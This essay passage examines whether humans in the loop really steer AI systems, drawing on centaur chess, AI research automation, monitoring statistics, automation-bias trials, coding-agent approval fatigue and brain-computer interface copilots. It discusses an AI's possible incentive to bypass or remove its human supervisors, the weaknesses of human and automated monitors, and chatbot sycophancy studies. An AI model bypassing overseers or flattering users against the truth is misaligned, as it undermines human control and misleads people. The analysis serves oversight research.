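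The removal argument fails if the AI is already aligned with the person. Blocking the plans that the person wants to block would then also serve the AI's goals, so L would be zero or even negative. But the AI must be aligned with that particular person, because an AI aligned with the company that made it could still have a reason to bypass its user.

Alignment would also make niplav's constant-factor argument less worrying, because falling behind an AI matters less when it is trying to do what the person wants. But the person would still be a bottleneck. A company with a perfectly aligned AI could still work faster by cutting out the staff who approve the AI's decisions, and the AI might agree that this was what the company wanted.

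Merging also has no clear purpose if the AI is aligned. Carl Shulman, a researcher quoted in the comments on niplav's post, calls the idea of creating aligned AI through brain interfaces "superfluous", because people would already need an aligned AI to link with. If they still wanted the link, the aligned AI could provide it later.

### Centaur chess

Chess players have tested the bottleneck argument for longer than anyone else. In 1998, a year after he lost to Deep Blue, Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both men could consult a computer. People came to call a player paired with a chess program a *centaur*. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in an ordinary rapid match shortly before, but with computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov lost his advantage in calculating tactics because both men had a machine to do it.

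In 2005 the website Playchess held a tournament that people, programs and any combination of the two could enter. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three ordinary computers. They were good at deciding which positions the programs should examine more deeply. In a 2010 essay about the tournament for the *New York Review of Books*, Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machine mattered more than the strength of the player or the computer.

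This was a success for the hybrid, eight years after a machine had beaten the world champion. Centaurs apparently kept an advantage for some time. The writer Kevin Kelly reported that in a similar event in 2014, centaurs won 53 games and programs working alone won 42, although the two groups may not have had equally good hardware.

Programs have since improved so much that a free one on a phone can beat any human player. A person who overrules such a program is usually making a mistake. Any remaining human contribution should be easiest to see in correspondence chess, where players are allowed to use programs and have days to consider a move. Nearly every game in its recent world championship finals has ended in a draw.

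The draws could mean that players no longer add much to their programs, or that programs defend so well that nothing a player adds can win the game. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly, so there may be hardly any room left for improvement. Research and business have no obvious ceiling of this kind. Chess still supports the view that the human contribution shrinks, but it suggests that this can take a decade or more after the machine overtakes the person. It isn't evidence for or against the removal argument, because a chess program gains nothing by getting rid of its partner.

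### AI development in 2026

Developing AI is a better test because nobody has reached a ceiling in it and the companies have strong reasons to go faster. Anthropic says its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

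People still do much of the directing. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports Anthropic's later claim that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. It didn't work fully autonomously in any area that the company measured. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic produced the figure itself from about 15,000 tasks in July's internal records, using Claude models both to study how the work was done and to rate how automated it was.

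Staff surveys have similar weaknesses. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that the newest model let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks this was somewhat too high. METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, reviewed a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report and thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions.

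Anthropic itself cites Amdahl's law, and says that human code review has become a new bottleneck as staff produce more code. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it enters the codebase. Anthropic uses the reviewer both for speed and to catch bugs, and estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai website.

Other companies seem to have the same problem. According to GitClear, a code analysis company cited in Osmani's *Agentic Code Review*, AI users produce roughly four times as much code but deliver only about 12 per cent more value, and people still have to review all the code. GitClear's Bill Harding says part of that 12 per cent arises because stronger developers are more likely to use AI. On GitHub, where much of the world's software is stored, more than one in five code reviews now involves an agent.

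People also do a very small part of the monitoring. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any time in August. An automatic monitor checks every action before it happens, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a person. These may be the right 50, but people depend on the software to choose them.

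The evidence doesn't fit the strictest version of the bottleneck argument. Kwa (2026), who works at METR but was giving his own opinion, supposed that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If the rest of their work were a strict bottleneck, so that extra code was useless without more of everything else, they could have used at most twice as much code, but they produced eight times as much.

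Kwa therefore used a standard economic model in which extra code helps less and less but never becomes useless. If M is the increase in code and β the share of time that researchers used to spend on it, their total output rises by

M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5 after allowing for the lower value of some of the new code. He acknowledges that the true figure could be below 2 if AI writes longer code for the same purpose or if researchers ask for code they barely need. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. He also notes that research depends on computing power, and that a 2.8-fold increase in what researchers produce might speed up overall AI progress by only about 1.8 times. If so, computing power would still limit the progress of a company that removed its researchers.

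People at Anthropic still contribute mainly by choosing what to work on. In an April 2026 experiment, Claude agents investigated whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored each team by how much of the gap between a poor result and an ideal one it closed. Two people closed 23 per cent in about a week, and the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined working time. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

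Even this contribution may be shrinking. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher was about to make a mistake and asked its models what to do next. A Claude judge rated the suggestion of the best model from November 2025 above the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time. For the best model from April 2026, the figure was 64 per cent. This selection gave the models an advantage. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time.

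People's share of the work has fallen very quickly, while their share in directing it has fallen less. That is roughly what one would expect if the researchers now mainly direct work that the AI does, though nobody knows how long they will be better at directing it than the AI.

### Reasons to keep a person anyway

A society can choose to keep a slower process. In chess, for example, tournament organisers ban computer help, and spectators still follow the human world championship because they want to see what people can do, even though any phone could play better. This custom is unlikely to spread to work where customers only want the result. A law could require a person in such work, but every country that competitors might move to would need a similar law. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that governments have found that kind of cooperation very difficult.

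A law can also keep a person's role in place after they have lost their influence. Every act of the British Parliament still needs the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. Similarly, a company could keep requiring a human signature on every AI decision for centuries after the signature had stopped affecting anything. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a related proposal by the economist Robin Hanson, who hopes that AI systems would respect people's property as the young respect the savings of the retired. If that worked, people would be comfortable but might still have little control over the AI systems, just as pensioners don't usually run the company that pays their pension.

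Some decisions depend on a person for reasons other than skill. Voters want to choose their government even if a computer could predict their choice, and a defendant may accept a jury's verdict because it comes from other citizens. Anthropic notes that greater intelligence can't hold an election earlier than the constitution allows, "turn a stranger into an old friend in a weekend", or find out what a drug does over decades of use. The drug example only requires time, but the other two also require people. Replacing the people in a process meant to provide legitimacy would destroy the process rather than speed it up. The need for legitimacy therefore helps protect voters' role, but it does less to protect their judgement, because they could still come to rely on AI for advice about how to vote.

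Finally, temporary control may be worth having. Sotala and Yampolskiy think that enhanced or uploaded people might be able to control AI systems for a while, giving researchers time to develop better methods. If researchers could solve alignment in two years, an implant that kept supervisors ahead for 27 months would give them enough time, but 13 months would be too short. The implant's users would also have to spend that time on alignment. At Anthropic, only about 6 per cent of the computing power for AI research and development went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026, though the company cautions that safety research often needs less computing power than training new models.

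## Whether people in the loop actually steer

Having the last word gives someone control only if they can use it well. To do that they need, at a minimum, information about what the machine is doing, the competence to judge it, enough time, and the power to change what happens. But people who recommend keeping a human in the loop usually assume that whoever has the last word controls the result. Xu and colleagues, for example, write that a human "must be the ultimate decision maker" in both conventional automation and AI systems.

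### What a supervisor needs

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of how these are lost, describes industrial plants where automatic controls run the process and an operator watches for faults. Designers often automate because they think people are unreliable, but they still leave people the tasks they couldn't automate, which tend to include the emergencies.

Operators lose skill without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Someone who has only watched the controls for years may be a beginner again, and has to take over when the plant is malfunctioning and needs unusual skill. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first supervisors of automated plants were former manual operators, and that later generations would never learn what those operators knew. The same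 could happen to programmers who learn their job by reviewing code written by AI.

Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who suddenly has to take over from a machine hasn't had that chance. Automatic controls can also hide a fault by compensating for it until they no longer can. And if a company uses a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, the operator can't check its decisions by repeating the reasoning and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge considered this an impossible task.

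Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. People also have little time to respond when a failure develops within seconds. For such failures, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

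Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show how supervisors can lack information or power. In October 2018, a faulty sensor caused software on a Lion Air flight to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had not mentioned the software in the pilots' manual. By March 2019 pilots knew about it, and an Ethiopian Airlines crew switched off the electric motor it controlled. But the aircraft was flying so fast that the crew apparently couldn't turn the backup wheel by hand. Investigators disagree about how much the crew's own handling contributed.

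A supervisor's power to intervene also depends on their employer. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Those operators could intervene only when the managers were away. An employee whose manager counts approvals per hour is in a similar position.

### How many errors a reviewer removes

Suppose an AI takes 1,000 actions and gets 20 of them wrong. A reviewer examines 30 per cent of the actions, chosen at random. Among those, she spots and corrects 70 per cent of the errors, but she also wrongly overrides 1 per cent of the sound actions. On average she catches 20 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 4.2 errors and adds 980 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 2.9, so the number remaining is

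20 − 4.2 + 2.9 = 18.7.

The company can truthfully say that it has a human in the loop, and its errors have fallen by about 6 per cent.

More generally, let e be the share of actions that are wrong, d the share of examined errors that the reviewer spots, and f the share of examined sound actions that she overrides. Review reduces the number of errors only if

d × e > f × (1 − e).

This reviewer removes as many errors as she adds when the AI makes about 14 errors per 1,000 actions. If the AI makes fewer, she adds more than she removes. The share of actions she examines doesn't change whether her reviewing helps or harms, so if it harms, having her review more actions increases the harm.

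| Arrangement | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer described above | 4.2 | 2.9 | 18.7 |
| She examines every action | 14.0 | 9.8 | 15.8 |
| She examines 30 per cent, chosen so that they contain 80 per cent of the errors | 11.2 | 2.8 | 11.6 |
| She examines 30 per cent at random, but the AI makes only 10 errors | 2.1 | 3.0 | 10.9 |

Choosing the right actions to examine helps more than examining all of them, and takes less than a third of the work.

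The table counts all errors equally, which is often wrong. If a missed error deletes a customer database and a mistaken override wastes ten minutes, the reviewer is worth having even if she adds more errors than she catches. But she would have to catch the serious errors, and the reviewer in the example is no better at catching those than any others.

### People, AI and the two together

The broadest evidence on real teams comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Vaccaro and her colleagues expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

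People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). So an organisation that cared only about the measured result would, on average, have done better to use just the person or just the AI, whichever performed better alone.

The average hides a large difference. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. Three of the experimental tasks used the same interface and an equally accurate AI, and two of them show the contrast well:

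| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73 per cent | 55 per cent | 69 per cent |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73 per cent | 81 per cent | 90 per cent |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine. If so, a supervisor needs competence both to do the task and to know when to overrule the machine. This is also bad for oversight in the long run, because as AI improves, people make the result worse on more tasks.

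These results may not generalise far. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Tasks that neither could do alone were excluded. The results also varied enormously. On creative tasks, such as producing a text or an image, the combination did better by 0.19, though this estimate is based on 34 results and could be due to chance. Loom's users create text, so the losses on decision tasks may not apply to them.

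Most of these experiments also predate the use of chatbots as assistants. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested a customised GPT-4 with 70 American doctors, who worked on 254 written cases between them. The doctors scored 75 per cent with ordinary reference works, 82 per cent when they gave their own answers before consulting the AI, and 85 per cent when they consulted it first. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent, which was not significantly different from the scores of the doctors who used it.

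In an earlier trial with the same cases, some of the same researchers found no significant benefit from giving doctors an ordinary GPT-4. The customised version may have helped because it was designed to compare its reasoning with the doctor's. But experience may explain part of the difference, since 32 per cent of doctors in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8 per cent in the later one. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews several such trials, also describes one on treatment decisions. Doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it, but they took longer and didn't necessarily outperform GPT-4 alone.

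These scores measure accuracy, not steering. A doctor who copied the AI's answer every time would have scored about 87 per cent in Everett's trial and contributed nothing. Testing whether people steer when it matters requires looking at the cases where the AI is wrong.

### When the AI is wrong

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries 16 exam-style questions each. The doctors answered, then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA and its cited sources, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

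That is a large improvement for the doctors. But one can also treat them as CORA's supervisors and work out from the published counts how they did. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of those. CORA was right in the other 644, and the doctors ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of those, mostly because they stuck to their own mistake. The number of errors was therefore

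92 − 31 + 67 = 128.

CORA alone would have scored 87.5 per cent. The doctors corrected a third of its errors but introduced about twice as many as they corrected. They "overrode" about 10 per cent of its right answers, so the 1 per cent in the earlier example was optimistic about the reviewer.

The doctors also became less accurate after seeing CORA's wrong answers. In the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, they had the right answer 48 times before seeing its answer and 31 times afterwards. This is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, although Chanda and colleagues note that the doctors were somewhat discriminating and did not simply defer.

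The doctors' choices depended on whether they thought a cited source supported CORA's answer. When they saw no support for a wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a source did support it, they kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the citations were not randomly assigned, so harder questions may have led to both the misleading citations and the changes of mind. Still, the doctors were judging the AI using evidence it had selected, and a supervisor in that position lacks independent information.

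Training doesn't seem to be enough to stop people from being misled by AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, and the others scored 84.9 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points.

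The advice contained errors in only half of the cases. If the doctors did equally well on the other half, the bad advice lowered their scores by about 28 points on the cases where it appeared. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger still. However, every doctor in the trial had access to some AI advice, so the results don't show how bad advice compares with no advice.

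Experience helps people somewhat in resisting wrong suggestions from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated, and few hospitals would keep using a product that was wrong so often. But rarer errors should be harder to notice, which in a way makes the result more worrying.

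### What people do with coding agents

Doctors in a trial know that someone is studying them. The best data on ordinary supervision come instead from coding agents, which ask their users for permission many times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", meaning people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

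Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. By itself this figure doesn't show that they are careless, since most requests are probably for safe, routine commands and a careful user might approve just as many.

The software vendor Hyrax reports a more informative test, in which human testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent), while Anthropic's classifier, which checks each command automatically, blocked 937. The testers caught about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. If the reviewer in the earlier example examined every action but caught errors at the testers' overall rate, she would find fewer than 3 of the 20.

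Hyrax's account is second-hand, and Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it was making the automatic check the default. Still, the fall from 17 to 5 per cent is what Bainbridge would have expected.

Users seem to pay much more attention to plans, rejecting 39 per cent of those Claude Code proposes, according to Hyrax. A plan comes once per task, in ordinary language, and concerns what the user wants done. So people may be steering the agent without checking each step. That may be a sensible use of limited time, but a good plan doesn't prevent the agent from running a dangerous command while carrying it out.

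Experienced users supervise the agent differently from new ones. According to figures the website jc-aiwiki collected from an Anthropic study, new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the most experienced did so in more than 40 per cent. Yet the rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5 to about 9 per cent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users as stepping in when something seems unusual. If so, they have moved from approving each step to supervising from a distance, as the US military planned to do with its robotic weapons.

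*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that the product asked for approval by default, so part of the change may come from users changing a setting they had never liked. The interruption rate also doesn't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. Half of the agent's turns last less than about 45 seconds, short enough for anyone to watch. The longest last more than 45 minutes, which exceeds Bainbridge's half-hour limit on sustained attention.

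### Rules that require a person

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a human in the loop. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict fully automated decisions. Others require that officials be allowed to depart from the algorithm's recommendations, or that human involvement be "meaningful".

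Green argues that these policies have two flaws. First, people mostly can't do what the policies ask, for reasons like those above. Second, because the policies assume people can, an agency may justify adopting a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who is supposed to catch its errors. When something goes wrong, that official gets the blame. Green concludes that ineffective oversight can be worse than none, because it makes a bad system look acceptable.

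He would require the agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all and that evidence supports the proposed oversight working. The public would then be able to review the agency's case and reject it.

One objection to this test is that officials do more than catch errors. A citizen who thinks a decision is wrong can argue with a person, and may value this even if the person is no more accurate than the machine. But this requires an official who is willing and able to change the decision, so it hardly justifies having one who approves whatever the AI recommends. An agency would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model, because the result can depend on the AI's error rate. The reviewer in the earlier example passes when the AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 actions and fails when it makes 10.

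Some laws now mention automation bias by name, including Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, under which the overseers of high-risk systems should remain aware of it. But the doctors in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI output critically and still followed bad advice.

### An AI copilot for a brain-computer interface

A person using a brain-computer interface acts instead of approving, which might seem to avoid the problem. Johannes Lee and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested an interface with an AI helper in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025). A cap of electrodes records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, without surgery, and a decoder uses the recording to estimate which way the user wants to move a cursor or a robotic arm.

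The scalp signal is weak and noisy, so the movements are erratic. The copilot infers the user's goal from the decoded signal and information about the task, such as where the targets are, and then helps with the movement. For the robotic arm, the copilot gets the positions of the blocks from a camera.

Four people took part, one of them paralysed. With the copilot, the paralysed participant hit targets with the cursor at 3.9 times the rate he managed without it. He also used the arm to move four blocks to assigned places in about six and a half minutes, which he could not do at all without the copilot.

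This is a gain in control by Chin and colleagues' definition. The participant indicated the target and the AI contributed much of the path. Few people would mind this, because someone who wants a cup of tea cares which cup the arm picks up, but not how its elbow bends.

However, the experimenters chose the targets, and the copilot had no reason to expect one more than another. A copilot in someone's home would learn habits. Suppose its owner wants the mug on 90 per cent of occasions and the glass on 10 per cent, and that the brain signal points to the right object 70 per cent of the time. One day the owner wants the glass, and the signal points to the glass. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the owner wants it is

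(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.21.

The copilot therefore reaches for the mug, and if it acts on a single signal, it will do so every time, whatever the signal is. It will be right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a device that simply followed the signal, but the owner will have no influence on any of its choices.

This example is hypothetical, and Lee's copilot works differently. The problem also has easy remedies. If the copilot waits for three independent signals and all of them point to the glass, the glass becomes the more likely choice. A device could also ask its owner, or give them a reliable way to say no. But the example shows that a higher success rate doesn't prove the person is steering, so tests should include goals that the AI is unlikely to predict.

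### Feeling in control

The owner might not notice. Psychologists have found several ways to mislead the *sense of agency*, which is the feeling of causing one's own actions and their effects.

In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley had two people move a cursor together over pictures of small objects. One of them was secretly working for the researchers and sometimes forced the cursor to stop on a particular object. The other person was more inclined to say they had intended the stop if they had heard the object's name through headphones a few seconds earlier. Thinking of the object just before the cursor stopped made the stop feel like their own doing.

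In 2010, Margaret Lynn and colleagues told participants to move a line on a screen by thought, using a fake brain-computer interface. A computer program actually controlled the line. People reported more intentions to move it when it moved often than when it moved rarely.

Nathan Evans and colleagues used a real interface in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (2015). They sometimes altered what participants saw, so that the cursor's movement didn't match the decoded brain activity. This usually reduced the feeling of control. But when the alteration corrected a badly controlled movement, participants could feel strongly in control, and the feeling could grow as the correction got larger.

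A helpful copilot corrects bad movements, so its users may feel most in control when it is guiding most of the movement. The same could happen with the AI layer that Musk expects to feel like oneself.

People's sense of agency is still some guide to whether they are in control. Bruno Berberian and colleagues (2012) gave people a simulated aircraft with different levels of automation and found that they felt less in control as the automation increased. People apparently notice when a machine takes over openly, but they may notice much less when it takes over by doing what they were already trying to do.

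Gutoreva and colleagues describe a related ability, *source monitoring*, which is people's ability to keep track of whether they saw something, inferred it or heard it from someone else. The doctors in Chanda's study knew which answer was CORA's and could at least decide how far to trust it, but some of Loom's users seem to have nearly lost track of what came from Loom and what was their own. Researchers could test this ability in a copilot's users by recording each user's choice in advance, having the copilot occasionally choose something else, and checking whether the user notices and can stop it.

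### Designs that give people more control

A common recommendation is that people form their own judgement before they see the AI's, but the evidence for it is mixed. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who answered first did no better overall than those who consulted the AI first, and scored 8.9 percentage points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the AI was usually right, so following it tended to raise scores, and the trial didn't test whether answering first protects people from bad advice. Chanda's doctors all answered first, and when they were right and CORA was wrong, they still gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases.

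Zana Buçinca and colleagues provide more direct support in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, such as having them decide first or wait for the suggestion to appear. In their experiment with 199 people, these measures reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations alone did, but didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, which is a problem for any company that wants people to keep using its product.

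When people answer first, their answers can also influence the AI. Everett's doctors pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and the AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of cases, its list still contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. A second opinion is much less useful if it partly copies the first. Software can easily prevent this by sending the AI only the case and holding back the doctor's answer until both have finished.

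An AI's explanations help people less than one might expect. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence significantly affected how well teams performed. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

Telling people where to look seems to help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI could consult ChatGPT on six cases. The researchers had again put deliberate errors into three of the recommendations. They also told half the doctors how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, and showed them a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points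 higher than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is an example of the third row of the earlier table, since the traffic light points the doctor to the cases most likely to be wrong. But the doctors in this trial relied on other AI models to know when to doubt the first model. The researchers had inserted the errors by hand, so the other models had no particular tendency to make the same ones. Models trained on much the same text may naturally make the same mistakes, and the light would then show green for a wrong answer.

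Dividing the work has the strongest evidence. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, software gave each mammogram a risk score. Two radiologists read the high-risk scans and one read the others. Under the usual system, two read every scan. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and needed 44 per cent fewer readings, with hardly any increase in false alarms. The trial shows that AI can improve radiologists' work in real clinics. It had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added.

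Bainbridge's own suggestions were mostly about keeping operators capable. She wanted them to control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or failing that to practise on a simulator. She thought automatic systems should fail obviously instead of getting gradually worse. If people had to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that people could follow, even if this was less efficient. Following that last suggestion would put a company at a disadvantage against competitors that don't slow down.

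Designers can also control the human part too tightly. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers treat variation in how people work as a liability, even though few of their safety measures would work without it. A strict checklist might reduce the reviewer's wrong overrides from 1 per cent to almost nothing, but it might also have made Stanislav Petrov report a false alarm as an American missile attack.

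An organisation can test its reviewers by planting errors, as airports do when they insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making the machine fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Airports largely avoid this by immediately telling the screener that the weapon wasn't real. A company that did the same with its AI's actions would learn its reviewers' d, and it could learn f by also planting sound actions that look suspicious.

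## Whether coupling corrects errors or amplifies them

A reviewer who approves or rejects an AI's action deals with each mistake once. In a closer hybrid, the AI's output also affects what the person asks next, which in turn affects the AI's next output. The person and the AI can therefore correct or amplify a mistake over many exchanges, and the hybrid may end up far less or far more wrong than either would have been alone.

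### A model of shared errors

Suppose a person and an AI are estimating the same quantity. Let x be the person's error and y the AI's. In each round, each side corrects part of its own error and keeps 0.7 of it, but also takes on a share b of the other's error:

new x = 0.7x + by

new y = 0.7y + bx

The numbers are only an illustration, and real errors don't follow such a simple rule. If both sides start with an error of 10, the results are:

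| Share taken from the other side | Change per round | Error after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0 (each works alone) | Shrinks by 30 per cent | 0.3 |
| b = 0.2 | Shrinks by 10 per cent | 3.5 |
| b = 0.4 | Grows by 10 per cent | 26 |

With b = 0.4, the shared error grows to about 2.6 times its original size after ten rounds, although either side would have recovered almost completely alone. At b = 0.3, each side takes on as much error as it corrects, so the error stays constant. Below 0.3, the pair recovers, but more slowly than either side would alone.

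Coupling helps cancel errors that run in opposite directions. If the person's estimate is 10 too high and the AI's is 10 too low, each round multiplies both errors by 0.7 − b, so with b = 0.4 they shrink to 3 after one round. Strong coupling is therefore most useful when the two sides make opposite mistakes, although it does the most harm when they make the same one. If only the person starts out wrong, by 10, then with the same b both sides are wrong by about 13 after ten rounds, because the person's error feeds into the AI's estimate and then back into the person's.

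### Biases that pass from people to AI and back

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested each step of a human–AI feedback loop separately. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers classified sets as "more sad" 65 per cent of the time.

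A new group of 50 people then did the task. After each answer, they saw the network's answer and could change their own. Their share of "more sad" answers rose from 51 per cent in the first block of trials to 61 per cent in the last. These figures count only the answers given before seeing the network's answer for that set, so people had learned the bias and weren't just copying. When Glickman and Sharot put people in the network's place, the bias didn't grow at any stage.

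The network amplified the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct answers and switched 3 per cent of them to "more sad", its bias was also 3 per cent. When they trained it on random answers with the same slight tilt, its answer was "more sad" every time. This makes sense for a system trained to match its data, because if the pictures don't help to predict the answers, the best guess is always the more common answer.

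People also gave more weight to answers that they thought came from an AI. They changed their answer in 33 per cent of cases where the network disagreed with them, but in only 11 per cent of cases where another person did. When the researchers presented other people's answers as an AI's, the figure was 32 per cent. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* similarly reports that people rated an artificial agent as more competent and trustworthy than a person who had performed identically. In the model, a belief like this would raise the share of the AI's error that the person takes on.

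The face experiment didn't test the full feedback loop, because nobody trained a second network on the last group's answers. Glickman and Sharot also don't know how long the learned bias lasts. When people worked alone, their small initial bias faded with practice, and the learned bias might fade too.

Their paper contains equally good evidence of correction. In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. An algorithm that overstated the figure by about 25 points raised their average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. An algorithm that was always right cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. In both cases people gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so here too they had learned from it. They thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the biased one had influenced them just as much.

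### Chatbots that agree with their users

Unlike the network in the face experiment, a chatbot often changes its answers to suit its user, so the two can influence each other. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of the truth. They can measure part of it by asking a model the same question with and without a remark such as "I think the answer is X", where X is wrong, and counting how often the remark turns a right answer into a wrong one. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* uses this method and finds that training a model to be friendlier can make it more sycophantic.

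*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with people who gave advice on the same personal questions. The models approved of users' past or planned actions 49 per cent more often than the people did. In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people each discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Those given a flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25 per cent more "in the right" than those given a franker one, and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

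This controlled result comes from comparing two chatbots, so some of the difference could come from the frank chatbot making people more willing to apologise, which would be evidence of correction. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, so its users may have missed a point of view that would have changed their minds.

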